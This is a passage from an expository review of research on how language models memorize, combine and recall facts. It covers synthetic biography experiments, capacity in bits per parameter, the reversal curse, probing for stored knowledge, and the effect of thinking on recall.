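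The researchers then supplemented the pretraining text with statements that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture of statements, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% in every version of the experiment. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people, not a general ability to combine facts.

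Added statements that left out the friend's name helped, but those that named the friend did not help on their own and left accuracy at about 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Llama 3 8B after training on both facts in one document. Llama's size, more than 60 times that of the smallest of these models, or its earlier training on ordinary text might explain the difference.

In a real corpus, related facts often appear close together, and some documents state the combination outright. Nobody knows how well such text can replace the artificial statements that Karmim and colleagues used. They also used models that are tiny by current standards, and they argue that larger ones would do no better because the training signal is missing. But models with seven or eight billion parameters do combine about half of the facts they learned in ordinary pretraining.

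Pretraining at a larger scale has produced only a weak ability to combine two stated facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens of public text. The test prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Although the prompt contains all the facts needed, among models of the standard design only the largest did better than guessing, scoring about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

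### Counting the combinations

If a model can learn what documents jointly imply, a list of single documents doesn't contain all the candidates for what it may have learned. Someone would also have to consider combinations. A corpus of $n$ documents has

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten documents form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Twenty documents form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so twice as many documents give about four times as many pairs and more than nine times as many sets of three. A billion documents form about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs, far too many to check one by one.

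Many combinations of documents can also imply the same fact. The distances from Paris to 500 known cities form 20.7 million sets of three, and a large share of those sets would be enough to locate Paris roughly. Deleting even a hundred of the documents would leave millions of sets that locate it. A filter for a hazardous subject can't rule out that the remaining documents still imply what it removed.

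Most combinations of facts imply nothing, however. The 693 chains that Balesni and colleagues invented consist of 1,386 facts, which form 959,805 pairs. Only 693 of those pairs, or one in 1,385, share a bridge. Software could find these pairs without checking all the others by looking for facts that have a name in common. A bridge that appears in many facts creates more such pairs. If 100 people have Scala as their favourite language and the corpus gives four facts about Scala, these 104 statements yield 400 two-step facts.

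Longer chains add more candidates. In the invented population with friends and enemies, each person has six details of their own, such as a birthday and a university. Another 12 details are one relationship away (the friend's birthday, the enemy's university and so on), 24 are two relationships away, and the number doubles with every further relationship. But longer chains are much harder to learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found, as Karmim and colleagues summarize it, that the training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Karmim and colleagues' own best model answered 76% of two-step questions about some people, but only about 1% of three-step questions about the same people.

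Software that listed every chain in a corpus would therefore produce mostly facts that the model can't state without writing out the steps. The model has probably not combined an arbitrary pair of facts from separate documents. It is more likely to have done so when thousands of documents point to the same conclusion and the conclusion is something the model already knows well, as with Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues supplied those conditions, with thousands of examples in a uniform format about each hidden fact. Real corpora contain a lot of irrelevant text around any such evidence, though their variety might also help. The researchers judged that models of the time were unlikely to draw the much more complex conclusions that would matter for safety. The largest models trained on new facts in these experiments were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released in 2023 and 2024. How often current frontier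 models draw such conclusions is an open question.

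## Synthetic biographies: how wording and order decide what can be asked

A model can memorize a document word for word and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of the series *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on the same invented biographical facts in different wordings and sentence orders. Each person's details appeared about 540 times in every training run, but the models could later answer anywhere from 4% to 97% of the questions, depending on the version they were trained on.

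### One hundred thousand invented people

Each person had a unique name and six details: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The researchers drew the details at random, except for the city of work, which was always where the employer had its headquarters. Each biography had one sentence per detail, and the researchers picked each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ". Her name appeared only in the first sentence, and the others used "she".

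The main model had 124 million parameters and was trained from scratch only on biographies. In the basic version of the data, each person had one biography, and all the biographies followed the same sentence order. In the richest version, each person had five biographies that differed in wording and order. Both versions used the same number of training steps, so each of the five biographies appeared only about 108 times in training.

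The researchers then fine-tuned the model on six questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with answers for half of the people, and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. Fine-tuning showed the model the form of the questions without revealing any of the test answers. Only exact answers counted as correct.

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Correct answers |
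|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one version | same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | one version | random | 4.4% |
| 5 | different | same for everyone | 41% |
| 5 | identical | different | 70% |
| 5 | different | different | 96.6% |

Poor memorization can't explain the low scores. In the biographies themselves, the models correctly predicted well over 99% of the tokens that state the details. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, failed in the same way after 1,350 exposures to each person.

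Even 9.7% overstates what the basic model could do. It correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. That adds 5.5 points to the average over six questions. Always answering "New York" would get the city of work right for 13.7% of people and add another 2.3 points, which leaves only 1.9 points for the other four questions combined.

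### Attached to the name or to the words before it

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the models stored these details. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a model's internal numbers, while the model stays almost unchanged. The researchers ran biographies through the model and placed probes just before each of the six details. If a probe can extract Anya's employer near the start of the biography, before any other detail has appeared, the model must have connected the employer with her name.

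In the basic version, the employer probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies, it was right 99.9% of the time from the first position.

The basic model could predict the employer without using the name, because the birth date, birth city, university and major came earlier in the biography. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, which make 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city alone identify almost everyone. A model that has learned to predict Meta Platforms from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" gets the same low loss as one that has learned where Anya works, but it can't use that association to answer a question that contains only her name.

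When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has only the name to predict it from. This probably explains why one random order per person didn't help, since only one of each person's details then comes first. With five random orders, the average number of details that come first at least once is

$$6\left(1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{5}\right)\approx3.6,$$

or 60% of them. The model answered 70% of the questions in that version, and nearly all of them when the wording varied too, so it must also have attached some details to the name that never came first.

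The researchers also trained probes on the name alone. The probes' accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that each model could answer after fine-tuning. When pretraining had not linked a detail to the name, none of the fine-tuning settings they tried could compensate. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend that developers reword rare but important documents before pretraining. Results from the larger Hubble model are consistent with this advice, since it recalled often-repeated biographies better from a name alone when the copies had been reworded.

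### The same biography among different neighbours

A model can sometimes learn to answer questions about a person from a single biography. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Each person had one biography, written in the standard order. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training text in that run, a far larger share than in an ordinary corpus.

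Text about other people can also help. The researchers took the version with one biography per person in random order, where the model had answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. After they fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, it correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, whose biographies had not changed. The same method raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3% on more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

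The added text helped only if it resembled the biographies. Wikipedia articles and books did not help, and the gain was smaller when the celebrities' sentences varied in order but the original people's did not. The model apparently learned from the celebrities to attach details of this kind to names, and then did the same for everyone. Its ability to answer a question about Anya therefore depends partly on how the corpus presents unrelated people.

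### Two bits per parameter

Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used similar biographies to measure how much a model can store. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The number of equally likely possibilities determines how many bits a detail contains:

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
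| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. The total is about 47.6 bits per person. To find how many of these a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its loss on the tokens that state the details and ignored the standard phrases around them. If $\ell$ is that total for an average person, calculated with natural logarithms, the model has stored

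$$47.6-\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

bits about each person. A model that is certain of every detail has a loss of zero and has stored all 47.6. One that has narrowed an employer down to two equally likely companies is missing one bit. A similar calculation covers the names, since the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to people in the data. For $N$ people, a perfect model needs about $\log_2(160\text{ million}/N)$ bits per name.

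After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models had stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with one million to half a billion parameters, whether deep or wide. After 100 exposures, the best models had stored about 1 bit per parameter.

A model with one billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest in the experiment, could store 2 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Each person would take 47.6 bits for their details and 2 bits for their name, so the model could store biographies of about 40 million people, or 200 million facts, counting five details each and leaving out the pronoun. At 73 tokens per biography, 1,000 exposures to each person would take 2.9 trillion tokens of training. With only 100 exposures each, the model could store 1 billion bits, enough for about 20 million people.

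These figures apply to a corpus of only useful biographies. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described people from a separate population of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. After 100 exposures, the models had stored only a twentieth as much about the people in the useful biographies. In the example, that would leave room for fewer than a million people. The loss shrank with more exposures, and it disappeared when the filler repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. Starting every useful biography with a special marker also reduced the loss, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a website's name at the top of each of its pages.

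A model can store facts without being able to answer questions about them. In the runs with varied biographies, the researchers confirmed that fine-tuned models could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored, with a modest loss in models at full capacity. But when each person had one fixed biography, the models still stored almost 2 bits per parameter and could answer almost no questions. A billion-parameter model could store facts about nearly 40 million people this way and answer almost no questions that identify them by name.

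The figure of 2 bits per parameter is specific to this kind of material. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

This is harder to apply to real knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain, but they had to guess how many bits of knowledge are in 20.5 billion words. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes. The two estimates cover different collections, but they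 give very different impressions of how easily a model could hold the world's recorded facts.

### Trained on "A is B", asked for "B is A"

Every version of the biographies put the person's name before the details. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions that reverse the order of the training text. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a unique description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 of these facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. A third group of 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

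The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these sentences and tested them with new wordings. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

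Berglund and colleagues also gave the models a description and compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs. Each run had only 30 facts, so they could have missed a small effect, but the right name averaged slightly lower in 11 of the 12 runs. A larger dataset and different training settings didn't help. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

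The 30 wordings per fact made no difference here because none of them changed the order. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it learns to predict the film from the name, but the sentence doesn't require it to predict the name from the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation for all models that generate text from left to right. Similarly, the basic biographies failed because the model never had to predict an employer from a name alone.

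Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by making models predict the missing direction. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on texts that stated a fact twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. When the name was blank, the model had to work it out from the description. On Berglund's celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45.0%. When the researchers blanked out other words but never the name, accuracy was zero.

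The fine-tuned model didn't seem to have merged the two directions into one piece of knowledge. Its internal representation of a fact was far from its representation of the reversed fact, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores each direction separately, though their classifier would have missed a more complicated connection.

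Other remedies also change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They report far better results on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that a small change to the training data is enough to break the curse, without a new training method.

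Ordinary corpora contain many facts in both orders, which hides the problem for common facts. Suppose the description comes before the name in one mention out of ten. A fact with 100 mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but a fact with three mentions has only a 27% chance of doing so. Golovneva and colleagues argue that this is why the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

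Berglund and colleagues looked for the effect in real facts by asking GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent in the 1,573 resulting pairs, it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts per question. Parents of celebrities are mostly mentioned because of their children, so GPT-4's training data probably contains far more text in one direction. But the researchers couldn't check this, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid some questions about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same gap, though.

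### Closer to ordinary web text

Templates and single-sentence facts are very different from the text on most web pages. The fictional news reports, blog posts and encyclopedia entries in *FictionalQA* are much more similar to it, and models gained more from them than from fact sheets about the same events. Leaving out all the news reports or all the blog posts made little difference to how well a model predicted the answers.

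The experiment gives weaker evidence about the facts themselves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and compared its multiple-choice scores on both groups:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The gains are 13.4 and 12.9 points, and chance could easily produce a half-point difference with about 2,000 questions in one group and 1,000 in the other. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the facts of particular events.

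Some of it came from a flaw in the questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was one of the four options in almost a third of them, usually as an obviously wrong answer, and the untrained model often chose it. About a quarter of the questions on trained events that the model got right only after training were ones it had previously answered with that phrase. Documents about different events may also have more in common than the researchers intended, because one model wrote them all. *FictionalQA* therefore can't confirm that training on varied documents teaches a model to link facts to names, as training on the biographies did.

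### Which real facts are at risk

The biography experiments isolate the effects of wording and order by keeping everything else uniform. The models are tiny and trained only on biographies, and each person's details are unrelated to one another. In a real corpus, thousands of documents give Dante's birthplace in different words and positions, so a model has to learn to predict Florence from his name. Failures should be sharpest for facts that come from a single source.

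A fact that appears on one web page, however, usually gets too few exposures for a model to memorize it. A fact needs many nearly identical copies to end up memorized but unusable, like the facts in the basic biographies. A company's press release might meet this condition if hundreds of websites reprint it and nobody rewrites it. The names and dates near the end of the release would be most likely to end up this way, because the model can predict them from the text before them.

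Even then, the celebrity experiment suggests that a model may be able to answer questions about a fact if the text resembles others on subjects that the corpus covers more fully. If a footballer has only one short profile in a standard format, the profiles of thousands of better-known footballers could help, while the technical details of an obscure machine may have no similar texts to help. Developers now also include many questions and answers in pretraining data, which helped in the biography experiments. Nobody has measured how often these conditions let a model answer questions about single-source facts in a full-sized corpus.

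## Facts a model stores but does not produce

When Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on a single fixed biography per person, the models stored nearly every detail but could answer few questions about the people. Large models trained on ordinary text have a similar problem. To show this, researchers need to test storage without relying on the model's answer to a plain question. They can examine the numbers inside the model, or they can give it the text that originally surrounded the fact and check whether it can finish the sentence.

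### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of right answers ("NYC" and "New York City" can both be right), let $W$ be a set of plausible wrong answers, and let $S(q,a)$ be some score calculated from the model for the answer $a$. The degree of knowledge is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

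$$K(q)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big(S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big)$$

A $K$ of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, which counts as full knowledge.

The result depends on how answers are scored. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. Their internal score comes from a probe like those in the biography experiments. After the model has processed a question with a candidate answer, the probe uses the numbers in one layer to estimate whether the answer is correct. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

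One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
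| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs, and $K$ is the share in which the right answer scores higher. Generation probabilities order three pairs correctly ($K=0.375$). When the model checks the answers, it orders five correctly ($K=0.625$), and the probe orders all eight correctly. $K$ measures only the order, so the probe's $K$ is 1 although it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct.

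The full experiment used three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 random answers from the model and had another model grade them. For 64% of questions, the database's own answer was not among them, so the researchers added it.

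The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher in relative terms, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer always worked better than the other two external scores, so the models could recognize some answers they were unlikely to produce.

For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although no right answer had appeared in 1,000 samples and the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1%. The model could still have produced the right answer, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples ($0.997^{1000}\approx0.05$). But simply asking the model would rarely reveal that it had stored such a fact.

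Greedy decoding gave the right answer to 21.2% of questions. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the database's answer to the sampled answers raised it to 32.0%. So for about two thirds of the questions, the probe did not rank a right answer first even when the candidates included one. The models may never have stored those facts, or the probe may have failed to detect them.

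### Does a trained probe find knowledge or add it?

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled as right or wrong, so it might learn facts from the labels instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test, because a fact about one spouse reveals the other. The probe has only a few thousand weights, one for each number it reads, so it cannot store the manufacturers of hundreds of products it never saw in training. The information that distinguishes Volvo Buses from BMW must therefore come from the model.

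The probe could still have learned to detect something other than correctness. If the wrong answers in its training data were mostly ones to which the model assigned low probability, the probe might measure likelihood instead. If the right answers came mostly from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, it might detect whether the model had learned about the subject at all. The researchers therefore trained it on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model produced when sampled more randomly. They did not test whether a probe trained differently would have made these mistakes.

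The probe might instead have given higher scores to names that looked like clean database entries. It had learned from right answers that matched the database exactly and from wrong answers sampled with high randomness. When the samples contained no right answer, the researchers added one, and it was the only answer on the list that the model had not generated. They could have tested this explanation by also adding a wrong name from the database that the model had never generated. Luck is a less likely explanation, because the samples for spouse questions contained more than 200 different answers on average, and a random order would seldom put the added one first.

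Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, controlled for the probe's training. They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions and looked only at the first token of the right answer. When a model failed to rank this token first, they checked whether a probe on its middle layers scored it above the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. The probe did so for 27 to 31% of the failures. A probe trained in the same way with randomly assigned labels did so for 10 to 15%, about what guessing among nine options would give. This control is not perfect, because the real labels might have taught the first probe which answers are common, which random labels would not.

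The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its middle layers, found the right token in 23 to 42% of the failures. It needs no training, so it can't add facts from outside. However, the methods often succeeded on different questions, and the probe, the logit lens and a corrected version of the lens all found the answer in only 10 to 16% of failures. The overall share of failures with a readable answer is therefore better established than the result for any one fact.

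Ruscio and Thompson then changed the numbers from which the model calculates its next token, raising the support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83 to 92% of the failures, but the complete answer was correct in only 30 to 38%. The edit uses the right answer, so it might work even for a fact the model never learned, and these results aren't evidence that the models had stored the answers. Failures in which the middle layers contained the right token were no easier to repair.

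Researchers tested models on the same questions in different layouts. In 18 to 45 cases per model, the model answered correctly with one layout (such as "Question:" and "Answer:") and failed with another (such as "Q:" and "A:"). Copying the model's internal state from the successful version into the later layers of the failing one recovered the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the state came from a different question. The parameters were identical in both versions, so the layout must have determined whether the model used what it had stored. These results correct an earlier version of the paper, which processed the models' final states wrongly. The researchers withdrew one of that version's conclusions.

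### Finishing the original sentence

Tests that read a model's internal numbers can't be run on commercial models whose parameters are secret. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that needs only the model's answers. The test uses 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

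To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they give it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and ask it to continue. They also give it nearly the same text followed by a question about who the bassist was. To test recall, they ask four short questions without the article. Two are direct questions, worded differently, that ask for the bassist, who comes after the band in the original text. The other two are reverse questions that ask for the band.

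The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. Let $g(q)$ be the share of right answers among those that the grader can mark as right or wrong. If $E$ contains the two encoding tests and $Q$ the four recall questions, then

$$\text{encoded:}\ \max_{q\in E} g(q)>\tfrac12,\qquad \text{known:}\ \min_{q\in Q} g(q)>\tfrac12$$

A model has to pass only one test for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. The researchers asked the recall questions with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

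Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
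| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 56.7 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts. With thinking, that share fell to 11 to 12%. Most of their errors were therefore on facts they had stored, at least by this test.

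The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. Suppose a model passed each test with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would count as encoding $1-0.1^2=99\%$ of the facts, which requires passing at least one of two tests, but as knowing only $0.9^4\approx66\%$, which requires passing all four, even though recall was no harder than completion. Real results are not independent, but requiring correct answers in both directions still lowers the score. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones, but only about 65% in both directions. On direct questions alone, it failed on about 17% of its encoded facts, about half the share that the main result suggests.

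In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model and 47% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better, because the share of recall failures rose between the smallest and largest models. But a model that has encoded few facts has few it can fail to recall, so that share can rise even when recall of encoded facts improves.

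### Rare facts and reversed questions

To see whether rarity affects storage or recall, the researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Multiplying these rates gives the share of all facts that the model had encoded and could recall directly:

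$$0.945\times0.633\approx59.8\%,\qquad 0.995\times0.846\approx84.2\%$$

The difference is 24.4 percentage points. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, its result for rare facts would rise only to about 63%. Worse encoding therefore accounts for about 3 points of the difference, and worse recall for about 21. Ten of the 13 models had a substantially larger gap in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models.

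Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the questions came with four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder, and nine models did better on them. The researchers argue that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one, which would make the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues described a failure of recall rather than storage.

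The multiple-choice results don't establish that a model has stored a fact in the direction the question asks about. Suppose a model has learned only to go from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson. It can't name the band he helped to form. But if Love and Money is one of the options, it can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist. It would then choose the right option without having stored any link from Paterson to the band. Berglund's invented celebrities also support this explanation, since training in one order did not raise the log probability of the reversed answer above that of a random name. The Wikipedia facts differ in that many of them probably appear in both orders in the corpus.

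Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of the researchers' 104 comparisons. These compared overall success rates, so a model could have answered some questions only in one wording and a similar number only in the other. The layout experiment in *On the Tip of the Tongue* shows that this can happen to individual facts.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most with facts that the models had trouble recalling. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking.

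Thinking seems to mostly help a model retrieve facts it has stored, though the evidence isn't decisive. None of these questions needs several steps of reasoning. Thinking might instead produce more varied answers, one of which happens to be right, but Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently right, which more variety alone wouldn't explain. Thinking might also let a model work out the fact from other facts, but it recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. That low rate doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out.

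The Gemma models had no such training, and the researchers just prompted them to reason step by step. With that prompt, three of the four were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it every time. The benefit may therefore depend on training, though the models also differ in size and many other ways.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Thinking can be switched on or off in all three, so the same parameters answer in both modes. The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and counted how many questions had at least one right answer. Thinking raised this number in every model, in some cases nearly doubling it, so a user couldn't match its effect by asking a non-thinking model many more times. The benefit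 was no larger for questions labelled as complex, although there were few of these.

Some of the gain came from computation alone. A model runs through all its layers for every token, so writing more text gives it more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things. A single copy of the phrase helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

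The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off, but when it was on, the model listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking off. The model still answered correctly, whereas with meaningless text of the same length it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of such facts worked considerably better than meaningless text.

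This may be how a model recalls facts it has associated with the surrounding words instead of with a name. If a model learned a person's employer only from the details before it in a biography, it could write out those details first and then the employer. The king of Nepal example fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't show which facts the model learned this way.

A model's reasoning can also include false facts. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check each stated fact with a search engine. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still right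 less often, but this doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that they can recall more facts after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

Turning on thinking raises the share of facts that GPT-5 knows from 62% to as much as 84%, even though the training data and parameters stay the same. Predicting which facts a model will produce therefore requires knowing whether it will think before answering, even with complete lists of what was in its training data and what it stored.

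### Rare on Wikipedia and rare on the web

The encoding rates depend on which facts the researchers chose. Calderon and colleagues picked facts from Wikipedia because models were likely to have stored them, since developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their corpora. They also discarded any fact if a web search returned several possible answers to one of its questions. Many of the long-tail facts that Kandpal and colleagues studied had fewer than ten relevant documents in the corpus. Many of the rare facts on Wikipedia may have far more, because other sites copy, translate and repeat even little-read pages.

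Page views also measure how many people read an article, not how many training documents discuss its subject. An article on a minor treaty may have few readers even though historians have written about the treaty in hundreds of places. Millions of people may read the article on a new television series when very few documents about it existed before a model's training ended. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect measure and expect a better one to strengthen their results. A better measure would probably widen the gap in recall, but it might also widen the gap in encoding, in which case missing knowledge would account for more of the errors on rare facts.

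The encoding test can also count a correct guess as a stored fact, which makes encoding look more complete and recall look worse. The text before the missing words averages 116 words and may contain strong hints. To limit guessing, the researchers chose endings that were hard to guess and didn't allow thinking. Gemma 3 1B completed only about 14% of the facts, so a model can be fluent and still miss most of the endings, but a stronger model can infer more from the same hints. Testing each model on paragraphs about invented subjects, or about events after its training ended, would measure how often it guesses correctly.

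The Hubble biographies avoid this problem because they were invented and some were left out of the corpus. The larger model also did far better on these when the prompt included the rest of a biography than when it gave only the name, but the copies were worded identically, which probably made recall from a name harder.

### What changes in the account of the long tail

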